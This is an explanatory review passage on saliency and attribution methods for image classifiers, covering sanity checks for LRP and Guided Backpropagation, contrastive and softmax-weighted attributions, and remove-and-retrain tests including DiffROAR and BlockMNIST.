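Sixt and colleagues ran three tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 images from the ImageNet validation set, and repeated them on a small six-layer network. The random-logit test compares the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images.

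*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the parameter-randomisation test, which replaces the trained weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. One version randomises a single layer at a time, and another randomises layers cumulatively from the output down. A network with random weights in its last layer gives meaningless predictions, so a map that stays the same cannot be explaining the predictions. A companion test in the same paper, described in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), retrains the network on shuffled labels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reported that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, though Sixt and colleagues later confirmed a bug in its code that had made these two methods look unchanged in the early layers as well.

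The third test, cosine similarity convergence, measures the alignment that the theorem predicts. It places two random relevance vectors at the top of the network, passes both down with the method's rule, and computes the cosine of the angle between them at each layer. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The test used five random vectors per image and covered 1,000 paths.

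In the random-logit test, LRP with the z-plus rule, Guided Backpropagation and most of the other methods that modify the backward pass had SSIM values very close to 1. The remaining methods, including the gradient-based ones, scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example on VGG-16, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", each scaled to between 0 and 1, differed by 0.000371 in the L1 norm.

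Parameter randomisation produced the same two groups. In the cosine test, every modified method except the z-rule and DeepLIFT reached a similarity of at least 0.99 on at least one network. The alpha-beta rule converged at its usual setting of α = 2 and β = 1, so keeping some negative relevance does not always prevent convergence. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less on VGG-16, but its maps were noisier.

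The cosine test gives less direct evidence than the random-logit test about whether maps depend on the class. In convolutional layers it compares the vectors one position at a time, so even with a similarity of 0.99, the map for a zebra could be stronger on the left and the map for an elephant stronger on the right. The random-logit test compares whole maps, but a low similarity score only shows that the maps changed, and maps of random noise would also score low.

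DeepLIFT compares the input with a reference, such as a blurred copy, and passes the differences back through the network. Like the alpha-beta rule, it separates positive from negative relevance, but its rule for linear layers also lets one turn into the other. If a neuron counts against the class and an input reduces that neuron's activation, the input supports the class, so negative relevance times a negative weight becomes positive relevance. To test this explanation, Sixt and colleagues stopped positive and negative relevance from turning into each other. Each then passed through its own chain of effectively non-negative matrices, and the altered DeepLIFT converged as fast as the z-plus rule. This is the best evidence in the paper that the missing negative terms cause the problem, because the test changed only one part of a method that works.

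Sixt and colleagues mention researchers who used the z-plus rule to locate evidence for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. They acknowledge that such maps could still be useful, because local features of the tissue may be enough to reveal the disease. But the map for "healthy" would probably have looked the same as the map for Alzheimer's.

Whether a method passes the parameter-randomisation test also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images that each contained several objects, and trained one model to recognise the shape and another the digit. On these tasks, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation produced maps that highlighted the right object and looked different from a random model's maps. The random-logit test is less open to this objection when an image contains evidence for both classes, because the model stays the same and only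 the class being explained changes.

### The dispute over the cause

Gu and colleagues had proposed a different cause. They ruled out the approximation used to derive LRP's rules by proving that a more exact derivation gives the same rules. In their view, the map is determined by which neurons ReLU left active in the forward pass and which position held the maximum in each max-pooling region. Relevance can flow only through those neurons and positions, which are the same for every class.

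The pattern of active neurons and winning positions determines which pixels can receive relevance, but not how much each one receives. Gradient times input passes through the same neurons and positions, yet its maps changed with the class in the random-logit test and depended strongly on the class in the previous section's transformer experiment. Gu and colleagues' explanation also covers plain gradients, so it predicts that gradient-based maps should ignore the class too, which these tests did not find. The matrix product explains why the amounts of relevance in layer-wise relevance propagation are also nearly equal across classes, which their account leaves open.

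Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer a third account in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They show that the z-plus rule, Guided Backpropagation and similar methods all discard terms that would make the backward signal less like the network's activations. Without these terms, the signal aligns with the activations in each layer and finally with the image. For a network with one wide hidden layer and random weights that favour no direction, they prove that the map is approximately a copy of the input. This would explain why the maps look convincing and why they change little when the network's weights are randomised.

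To distinguish their account from Sixt and colleagues' matrix theory, Zheng and colleagues compared two ways of damaging the top layers of VGG-16. Replacing the weights with random values left the maps largely intact. Removing most of the weights, so that a linear layer kept only 0.25% of its input neurons, changed the maps markedly. Zheng and colleagues argue that the matrix theory predicts no change in either case.

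The experiment is less decisive than they suggest, because a matrix with nearly all its entries removed is likely to have columns of zeros or columns at right angles to each other, and the theorem excludes both. Their account still has wider scope, because it covers Guided Backpropagation, which applies ReLU to the backward signal and so is not a simple product of matrices. Sixt and colleagues agree that Guided Backpropagation fails for a different reason. But the alignment proof for several layers assumes that the weight vectors are at right angles and equally long, and Zheng and colleagues found that this assumption holds much better in random networks than in trained ones.

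The two explanations are compatible for the z-plus rule. Both attribute the problem to discarded negative terms. One shows that the maps for all classes approach a common map, and the other describes what that map looks like.

### Whether subtraction solves the problem

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes Contrastive LRP and a later variant, softmax-gradient relevance propagation, as class-discriminative. Sixt and colleagues accept that subtraction makes the maps more sensitive to the class, but say that the underlying convergence remains.

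The two-neuron example seems to favour the survey. Subtracting (0.496, 0.504) from (0.504, 0.496) gives (0.008, −0.008). Keeping the positive part and rescaling it gives (1, 0), the first class's starting values, so subtraction fully recovered the difference even though it had become tiny.

With only two neurons, though, there is only one way for the maps to differ. Suppose instead that each of three layers has three neurons and the matrix

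Z = [[0.55, 0.30, 0.15], [0.30, 0.40, 0.30], [0.15, 0.30, 0.55]]

Class B gets its support from neuron 2 at the top and class C from neuron 3, while neuron 1 counts against both. CLRP2 then subtracts the map that starts at neuron 1.

| Map after three layers | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class B, z-plus rule | 0.3330 | 0.3340 | 0.3330 |
| Class C, z-plus rule | 0.3015 | 0.3330 | 0.3655 |
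| Starting from neuron 1 | 0.3655 | 0.3330 | 0.3015 |
| Class B, CLRP2 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0315 |
| Class C, CLRP2 | 0 | 0 | 0.0640 |

Both contrastive maps now highlight feature 3 and almost nothing else. Subtraction removed the part that all the maps share, but the differences between maps also converge to a single pattern. The contrast between features 1 and 3 shrinks by a factor of 2.5 in each layer, while the contrast between feature 2 and the others shrinks by a factor of 10. After a few layers, only the first contrast is large enough to see, and B and C share it.

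Sixt and colleagues' claim therefore holds, but it matters more for some pairs of classes than for others. In a convolutional network, differences of position should last longest, because distant parts of the image mix slowly. This fits the finding that CLRP separates a zebra from an elephant beside it. Two species of bird whose evidence lies in the same few pixels are harder to separate, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their maps for similar classes remain similar.

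The same reasoning applies to contrastive excitation backpropagation, an earlier method that inspired CLRP2. Excitation backpropagation uses the z-plus rule, and its contrastive form subtracts the matrix for the reversed weights in the last layer before passing anything down. Because every later step is linear, subtracting first or last should give the same map, apart from scaling and the removal of negative values. Sixt and colleagues expect the contrastive form to lose its sensitivity to the class if the network has more fully connected layers below the last one.

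They also tested a remedy, composite LRP, which changes the rules instead of subtracting maps. It uses the z-rule in the fully connected layers at the top and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, randomising the weights changed the maps, but mainly by making whole regions brighter or darker, while the fine details within each region stayed the same. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, composite LRP still converged across the whole image. Like Guided Grad-CAM, composite LRP can show which region supports a class, but its fine detail carries little information about that class.

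### Later propagation rules

Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, give LRP a firmer mathematical basis by deriving the z-rule, the z-plus rule and the alpha-beta rule from a single optimisation problem. They use the same approach to design new rules. In their tests on VGG-16, the rules differed in how much their maps depended on the class being explained, and in faithfulness and stability. The z-rule was the least stable. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed its map by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for the other rules.

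Many current applications use the gamma rule, which keeps negative contributions but gives extra weight to positive ones. It equals the z-rule at γ = 0 and approaches the z-plus rule as γ grows, so its sensitivity to the class probably depends on γ. AttnLRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers, including the step that computes the attention weights.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compared these rules on a vision transformer, using 565 test images, and measured how much of the attribution fell inside the outline of the labelled object. The gamma rule and AttnLRP both scored 0.644, against 0.509 for the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 and 0.411 for the plain gradient. AttnLRP also did best on a version of the deletion test. A new version of the alpha-beta rule, which concentrates relevance on the strongest paths, scored 0.711 on the outline measure but did worse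 on the deletion test.

The same paper repeated the parameter-randomisation test. With all the transformer's weights randomised, the maps from the standard alpha-beta rule still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of any method tested. On VGG-16, maps from the epsilon rule, which adds a small constant to the z-rule's denominator to stabilise it, still had a correlation of 0.341. Although these values are well below 1, a map that explained the trained network should have a correlation near zero with a map of a random one.

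The gamma rule and AttnLRP perform clearly better than critics of the z-plus rule might have expected of LRP. But none of these scores compares the maps for two classes in the same image, and a map can fall inside the outline of a zebra whether it was computed for the zebra class or the elephant class. The z-rule and DeepLIFT, which both let negative terms affect the final map, still have the strongest direct evidence of class sensitivity.

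## Contrastive attributions: why this class and not another

Contrastive LRP subtracts one map from another to remove what the maps have in common. Subtraction is also useful for methods that don't have LRP's defect, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

### The logit-shift argument

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, turned this into a general objection to logit maps. Take a network with logits S_c(x), choose any function g(x) of the input, and add it to every logit:

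S̃_c(x) = S_c(x) + g(x)

Softmax cancels g, so the new network gives every input the same probabilities as the old one. The gradients do change:

∇S̃_c = ∇S_c + ∇g

Since g can be any function, someone could give the logit maps almost any shape without changing a single prediction.

The three-feature classifier from the first section shows the effect. Its weights were (3, 2, 0) for class A and (3, 0, 1) for class B, and every feature equalled 1. Suppose g is 10 times feature 3.

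| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Map for A | (3, 2, 0) | (3, 2, 10) |
| Map for B | (3, 0, 1) | (3, 0, 11) |
| Logits of A and B | 5 and 4 | 15 and 14 |
| Probability of A | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Map for A minus map for B | (0, 2, −1) | (0, 2, −1) |

Feature 3 is now by far the most important feature in the map for A, although it favours B. The difference between the two maps has not changed.

Lerma and Lucas (2023) tried this on VGG19, a trained image network, in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. The altered network made the same predictions, but its Grad-CAM maps highlighted an irrelevant corner of the picture for whichever class they chose. Maps computed from the probabilities stayed the same.

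The altered network is a different network, and the new maps describe its logits correctly, but users want to know about the prediction, which is the same. Training does not rule out the problem, because the loss depends only on the probabilities and so does not directly penalise a large term shared by all the logits. Neither paper measures how large this term is in unaltered networks.

Logit gradients can be arbitrary, yet they usually look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a logit also acts as a rough estimate of how typical an image is of its class, so its gradient points towards more typical images. To test this, they trained several versions of one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. An extra training term improved this estimate in one version and worsened it in another. They then erased the pixels that each version's gradients ranked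 as least important and measured its remaining accuracy.

The version with the better estimate had more accurate maps, though its classification accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Its gradients identified the standard network's unimportant pixels better than that network's own gradients did. This suggests that logit maps partly describe what a class looks like in general, rather than how a particular network distinguishes it from other classes.

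Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation, but they also show that the gradient of the loss can be manipulated. Adding a very fine ripple to the loss barely changes its value but can change its slope enormously. Subtracting maps therefore solves the problem of shared terms, but it doesn't prevent local slopes from being manipulated in this way.

### The gradient of a probability

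An obvious alternative is to explain the probability p_t of the target class t. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log p_t = S_t − log Σ_s exp(S_s)

The gradient of the last term is the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the probabilities:

∇log p_t = ∇S_t − Σ_s p_s ∇S_s

This sum includes the target class. Taking the target's term out of the sum, and using the fact that ∇p_t = p_t ∇log p_t, gives

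∇p_t = p_t(1 − p_t) · [∇S_t − Σ_{s≠t} (p_s / (1 − p_t)) ∇S_s]

The bracket contains the target class's logit gradient minus a weighted average of the other classes' logit gradients. Each of the other classes is weighted by its share of the probability not assigned to the target, so the weights add up to 1 and any ∇g common to all the logit gradients cancels. The factor in front scales the whole map without changing its pattern.

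In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Wang and Wang (2022) call the bracket the weighted contrast and compare it with two simpler rules. Mean contrast subtracts the average of the rivals, and max contrast subtracts only the rival with the highest logit. The rules give different results once the example includes class C, with weights (0, 1, 1) and a logit of 2. The probabilities of A, B and C are then 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, so weighted contrast gives B 88% of the weight and C 12%.

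| Explanation of class A | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit map | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean contrast | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Max contrast | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Weighted contrast | 0.36 | 1.88 | −1 |

On a dataset of 200 bird species, Wang and Wang found that Grad-CAM maps with mean contrast looked almost the same as ordinary Grad-CAM maps. This makes sense because mean contrast removes only what nearly all the classes share. A blue body is evidence for only a few species, so it barely affects an average over the 199 other classes. Subtracting an average helps LRP maps much more because they look similar across all classes.

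Max contrast has the opposite weakness, since it ignores every competing class except the strongest. In one photograph, the weighted map showed, unlike the max map, that the bird's head supported the third most probable species, the shiny cowbird, more than it supported the most probable one, the groove-billed ani.

For gradients, gradient times input, and Grad-CAM without its final ReLU, the weighted contrast is equivalent to applying the method to p_t instead of S_t, so it takes only one backward pass, whatever the number of classes. Many researchers don't report whether they explained p_t or S_t, and the choice may not be deliberate. Wang and Wang point out that PyTorch classifiers usually leave out the softmax, so people often apply methods designed for probabilities to logits.

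*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) describes the same confusion. In its tests, methods based on class activation maps did better when explaining probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients along a path did better with logits. Two papers' results for the same method may therefore not be comparable if one explains probabilities and the other explains logits.

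### Softmax weights in relevance propagation

*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) had already used these weights within LRP. The method starts with a relevance of p_t(1 − p_t) on the target class and −p_t·p_s on each rival class s, then passes these values down with the z-plus rule.

Iwana and colleagues object to the version of Contrastive LRP that penalises all other classes equally. Suppose there are 1,000 classes and the target is the zebra in a photograph of a zebra beside an elephant. The elephant class receives 1/999 of the total penalty, the same as a class that is nowhere in the picture. Softmax weights place most of the penalty on the elephant class if the network gives it most of the remaining probability. Iwana and colleagues also constructed a small network in which equal penalties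 cancel the relevance of the neuron that supports the target, so the map highlights the wrong input.

They repeated the ablation study of Gu and colleagues, which covers the highest-scoring patch, on VGG16 for both the correct class and the second most probable one. The second class often belongs to something other than the main object. Covering the patch chosen by their method lowered this class's probability more than covering the patch chosen by any other method tested, at every patch size from 1 to 9 pixels. Covering the pixel that plain LRP ranked highest raised the probability, presumably because that pixel lay on the main object.

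This is better evidence of class discrimination than the tests of Contrastive LRP in the previous section. But the method did poorly when the target object filled the whole image or was only a minor part of it. It also changes only the values at the top of the network, so Sixt and colleagues' convergence argument still applies.

### Do contrastive maps identify what separates similar classes?

A visible difference between the contrastive maps for two classes doesn't show that either map reflects what the network used. Under max contrast, the maps for the two leading classes are the same map with the signs reversed, so they would differ in any case. Wang and Wang instead altered the images and observed the network's response.

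They trained VGG-16 to distinguish similar kinds of bird, aircraft, food, flower and car, and selected images for which the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. For each of the top two classes, they kept only the regions with positive scores, or only those with negative scores, and blurred the rest. They then measured how the network divided its probability between these two classes. The Grad-CAM results for birds were as follows:

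| Class and method | Original image | Positive regions kept | Negative regions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable class, logit map | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.440 |
| Most probable class, weighted contrast | 0.710 | 0.845 | 0.248 |
| Second class, logit map | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.418 |
| Second class, weighted contrast | 0.290 | 0.776 | 0.137 |

On the logit map for the second class, a region's sign was almost useless for telling which of the two species the region favoured. The second class's share rose to about 0.41 whether the researchers kept the regions marked as supporting it or those marked as counting against it. With weighted contrast, keeping the positive regions made the second class the clear winner.

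Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the bird experiment with their own code. For the second class, keeping the positive regions gave 0.759 with weighted contrast and 0.461 with logit maps, while keeping the negative regions gave 0.199 and 0.402, respectively. They also blurred the same number of pixels for both methods, so the size of the positive regions cannot explain the better results with weighted contrast.

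Eriksson and colleagues had more trouble with other parts of the paper. Their heat maps had much larger negative areas than the published ones, one equation contained errors, and the original researchers had used a perturbation limit three times the one they reported. Eriksson and colleagues also question the scoring. They find the method's success unsurprising because it differentiates class probability, the same quantity used to score all the results.

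This criticism is strongest for an experiment in which Wang and Wang slightly raised or lowered each pixel's value according to the sign of its gradient. Across nine networks and 50,000 images, weighted contrast raised the target's probability the most. But for very small steps of a fixed size, the signs of ∇p_t give the best possible direction for raising p_t, so the result follows from calculus and provides little evidence about whether the map is a good explanation.

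The blurring experiment is less circular. Blurring much of a photograph is a large change, and a map based on local slopes could easily have failed to predict its effect. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend scoring deletion tests by probability or accuracy, because logits include the shared term. Still, how probability is split between two classes depends only on the difference between their logits, which weighted contrast, unlike ordinary Grad-CAM, was designed to explain. The result is good evidence that the contrastive maps show why the network preferred one bird to another. It doesn't show that they are better for other purposes, and Wang and Wang themselves report that logit maps are better at locating objects.

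The advantage of weighted contrast also shrinks when the network is confident. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test on images whose second class had a probability below 0.1. The leading class started with a share of 0.985, and keeping its positive regions changed that share to 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with weighted contrast. In such images, the remaining probability is often spread over many other classes whose gradients partly cancel, so the contrast subtracts very little.

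On a vision transformer, contrastive Grad-CAM mostly produced maps that seemed unrelated to the image. A method that traces attention back through all the layers worked better. In a picture of pad thai and rice, it highlighted the noodles for one class and the rice for the other.

### Choosing a rival

Softmax weights are unnecessary when the user already has a rival class in mind. A doctor may want to know why the software suggested one disease instead of another, regardless of how it scored the rest. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) phrases such questions as "Why P, rather than Q?" and answers them with Grad-CAM's weighting of feature maps, without changing the input image.

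The same idea applies to language models, which predict each word with a softmax over their vocabulary. In the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", many of the words might raise the logit of "are" because the sentence needs a verb. Subtracting the logit of "is" should cancel much of this effect and leave the evidence that the subject is plural.

Finer-CAM, the method of Zhang and colleagues, applies Grad-CAM to S_c − γS_d, where d is a class similar to the target c and γ sets the strength of the comparison. By default, γ is 0.6 and the method averages over the three most similar classes. The blue grosbeak and grandala example from the Grad-CAM section illustrates the effect of γ. The top row of the map covers the blue body, which both species share, and the bottom row covers the wing.

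| Map for the grosbeak | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 (ordinary Grad-CAM) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| γ = 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| γ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

With γ = 1, only the wing remains, and the cells add up to 0.6, the full gap between the two logits. At the default setting, the body is still the brightest part, but the wing is about half as bright as the body, up from 15%. The default also leaves 40% of any term that all the logits share, so it reduces the logit-shift problem without removing it.

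Subtracting two finished Grad-CAM maps would give the wing only 0.1 and 0.3, because ReLU has already removed the evidence against the grandala.

Zhang and colleagues scored the maps by masking the top 5% of pixels and measuring how much more the target class's probability fell than that of the most similar class. On this measure, which favors contrastive maps, Finer-CAM improved on Grad-CAM by about 10%, from 0.174 to 0.192 on a set of 525 bird species, from 0.101 to 0.112 on the 200-species set, and from 0.055 to 0.060 on cars. Scores on the ordinary deletion test, which considers only the target class, improved slightly on the first set and not at all on the others.

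Finer-CAM also located birds better on the 200-species set, with a score of 0.629 against 0.582. This seems to conflict with Wang and Wang's view that logit maps locate objects better. Finer-CAM may do better here because γ = 0.6 keeps much of the bird while removing some of the noise around it.

*SCOUT* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2020) multiplies three maps instead of subtracting one from another. A region scores highly if it supports the predicted class, gives little support to the rival, and raises the network's confidence. The confidence map is included because the other two often cover most of the object when the classes are similar, so their overlap is too coarse to isolate a small difference.

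The 200-species bird set includes the positions of 15 body parts and a description of each part, so Wang and Vasconcelos could check whether SCOUT highlighted parts that really differ between two species. They compared it with an earlier method that searches two images exhaustively for features to swap. On VGG16, SCOUT's precision was 0.84 and the earlier method's was 0.76 when the second species was random. When a weaker network had chosen a plausible alternative, the figures were 0.64 and 0.56, so both methods were less precise on similar species. SCOUT processed more than 26 images a second, while the exhaustive search took about 50 seconds per image.

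They also used SCOUT to teach people to distinguish two warblers. Before training, all participants answered "Don't know". They then studied ten pairs of pictures with the distinguishing regions lit and the rest darkened, and took a test without highlighting. Their average accuracy was 95%, compared with 77% for people who had seen the whole pictures and 60% for people who had seen random regions.

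The random-region control makes this study stronger than most tests with human participants, although it covers only one pair of species. The study shows that the highlighted regions contain features that distinguish the two birds, so the regions are discriminative with respect to the data. A good textbook illustration might have taught people equally well without revealing anything about the network.

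### Comparing an image with its counterfactual

Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals (DAC), a method by Eckstein and colleagues, contrasts two classes by comparing an image of one class with a version translated into the other. For each pair of classes, they train a generative network called a cycle-GAN to make this translation while changing as little else as possible. They keep a translated image only if the classifier gives the new class a probability of at least 0.8. The translated image then replaces the black image that methods such as integrated gradients normally use as a reference, so features that are the same in both images receive a score of zero.

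The pair also allows a more realistic version of the deletion test:

1. Select the highest-scoring region of the map.
2. Copy that region from the real image into the translated one.
3. Measure how much the probability of the original class rises.
4. Repeat with larger and larger regions, and compute the area under the resulting curve.

The area is the DAC score, which lies between 0 and 1 and is high if a small region is enough to restore the original class. Each pixel of the combined image comes from one of two plausible images, although the seams between them may look odd.

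Eckstein and colleagues used the score on handwritten digits and microscope images of synapses in fruit fly brains. The synapse classifier identifies which chemical a synapse releases. Human experts cannot do this from the images, so people have no expectations about what the map should highlight.

| Method | Digits, standard | Digits, paired | Synapses, standard | Synapses, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
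| Integrated gradients | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Pixel difference between the images | – | 0.84 | – | 0.63 |
| Random map | 0.46 | – | 0.41 | – |

The paired version of each method outperformed the standard version on both tasks, although the standard methods were at a disadvantage because they were not given the translated image that the test relies on. On the digits, subtracting one image from the other did as well as the best attribution method without using the classifier's gradients, so most of the success there comes from the image pair. On the synapses, DeepLIFT scored 0.16 higher than the pixel difference, which is better evidence that the maps reflect what the classifier used.

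Pairs of images are especially useful when the decision depends on something missing, because they can show where it would have been. An ordinary map can't highlight something that isn't in the image. In an artificial task, each image contained two of three shapes and the classifier had to name the absent one. Standard integrated gradients scored 0.48, no better than a random map, while the paired version scored 0.91.

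The method is impractical for many classes because it needs a cycle-GAN for every pair, or 19,900 for 200 bird species. It also gives no explanation when the translation fails. Eckstein and colleagues warn that the generator may reproduce only some of the differences between two classes.

### What a contrast leaves out

A contrast between two classes removes the evidence they share, even when that evidence is necessary to rule out every other class. In the three-class example, max contrast gives feature 1 a score of zero because it supports A and B equally. But erasing feature 1 changes the logits of A, B and C to 2, 1 and 2, which lowers the probability of A from 0.71 to 0.42, the same as that of C.

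Weighted contrast includes C but still underestimates feature 1, giving it a score of 0.36, about a fifth of feature 2's score. Erasing feature 1 lowers the probability of A by 0.28, more than half the drop of 0.45 from erasing feature 2. Feature 1's score is too low because softmax weights depend on the current probabilities, and C's probability is only 0.04 largely because of feature 1. The more a feature lowers a rival class's probability, the less weight that class gets and the less the feature's effect on it adds to the score.

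Leaving out evidence shared by both classes can hide serious errors. Suppose a hospital's scanner leaves a mark on its images, and a network has learned to treat the mark as equally strong evidence for pneumonia and tuberculosis. A map of "pneumonia rather than tuberculosis" would omit the mark, even if the network would have called the patient healthy without it. The logit map for pneumonia could reveal the mark, as could a contrast between pneumonia and "healthy", but the user would have to think to ask for one.

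## BlockMNIST: do gradients highlight features that carry the label?

A contrastive map leaves out what two classes share, but the pixels it keeps may still carry no information about the correct label. The deletion test is a poor way to check this, because erasing pixels may lower the network's score only by making the images unlike its training data.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this problem by training a new network on the erased images. Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

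1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. The share of pixels ranges from 10% to 90%.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Low accuracy means the attribution method found the informative pixels. Retraining makes a large difference. When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, and the original network failed because the images were unfamiliar.

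The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of retrained networks after 90% of the pixels are removed. Birdsnap contains photographs of birds, and Food 101 contains photographs of dishes.

| Pixels removed | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edge filter | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
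| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

The gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random choice, and worse than an edge filter that doesn't use the network. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, did even worse on the birds, where removing its top 90% of pixels lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. But squaring the gradients before averaging them (SmoothGrad-Squared), or taking their variance (VarGrad), did far better than random choice.

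Part of the poor result comes from the ranking rule, which puts large negative gradients at the bottom, as if they were unimportant. When Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the gradient's absolute value, all three basic methods did slightly better than random.

The good results are also less impressive than they look. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two random ways of removing half of each image in the 200-species bird set. Retrained networks were 71% accurate when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% accurate when they formed a single rectangle. Neither method uses the original network, so the shape of the removed area alone can change the score a lot. Blurring a map merges scattered pixels into patches and cannot add information about the network, yet it lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons.

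Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. Some of the first two methods' advantage may therefore come from the shape of the mask. The same may be true of Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found it among the best methods in a smaller run of the test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Comparing plain gradients with random pixels is fairer, since both remove scattered pixels.

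### DiffROAR

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, wanted to test a specific assumption, which is that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Remove-and-retrain examines only the top of the ranking, so they compared the top with the bottom. For each image, they ranked the pixels by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit. They then retrained one network on images that kept only the top k% of pixels and another on images that kept only the bottom k%, with all other pixels set to zero:

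DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A positive difference means that the pixels with the largest gradients carry more information about the label than those with the smallest, and a negative difference means that they carry less. A random ranking gives a difference of zero on average. At k = 100%, both networks train on complete images, so the difference disappears.

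DiffROAR uses only the map for the predicted class, so it tests whether the map highlights features that carry the label, but not whether the map changes with the class.

Shah and colleagues applied it to networks with standard and adversarial training. Adversarial training changes each training image slightly, within a limit ε, in the way that most raises the network's loss, and trains the network to classify the changed image correctly. The networks were multilayer perceptrons, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, and ResNets, which are convolutional. The baselines were random rankings and the gradients of a linear classifier, which are the same for every image.

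| Dataset | Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Perceptron | Positive at every k below 100% | Positive, and 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothes) | Perceptron | Near both baselines for most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | ResNet-50 | Negative below k = 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ImageNet in ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | Negative below k = 40% | Positive |

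Gradients of standard networks don't always fail. The perceptrons on SVHN passed. Two other convolutional networks, InceptionV3 and VGG11, scored about 2% and 1% at k = 20%, while DenseNet121 scored about −5%. With adversarial training, all three convolutional networks scored roughly 15%. Raising the limit ε increased the scores on all four datasets.

Changing the learning rate or other retraining settings made little difference, as did using the gradient of the loss. Retraining itself mattered, because without it both standard and adversarially trained perceptrons appeared to pass.

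The negative scores are the most surprising result, and the shape of the masks might explain some of them. If a network's largest gradients are clustered and its smallest are scattered over the image, the scattered pixels may give a better impression of the whole image. Song and colleagues did not test DiffROAR, however. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a retrained network may learn different features from the original, so they also built a dataset in which the informative pixels are known.

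### Digits beside an uninformative pattern

Each image in BlockMNIST consists of two blocks, one above the other. The signal block is a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, and this digit is the label. The null block contains a square crossed by lines and has nothing to do with the label. The order of the blocks is random.

Both standard and adversarially trained networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blacking out the null block almost never changed a prediction. A good map should therefore highlight only the digit. The gradients of the adversarially trained networks did, but the gradients of a standard perceptron and a standard ResNet-18 also highlighted the null block.

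Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. In their account, the gradient highlights where the signal lies in the current image and also where it lies in other images. To test this, they built BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always on top. The gradients of standard networks trained on these images highlighted only the digit. An image with its digit on top could belong to either dataset, but whether the gradient highlights its null block depends on where the digits were in the other training images.

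This is stronger evidence than the DiffROAR scores, because the experiment changes one thing and the correct answer is known. The results were similar with other pairs of digits and with all ten. Shah and colleagues also ruled out that the gradients were left over from the network's random starting weights, because gradients grew at least tenfold during training and were uncorrelated with their initial values.

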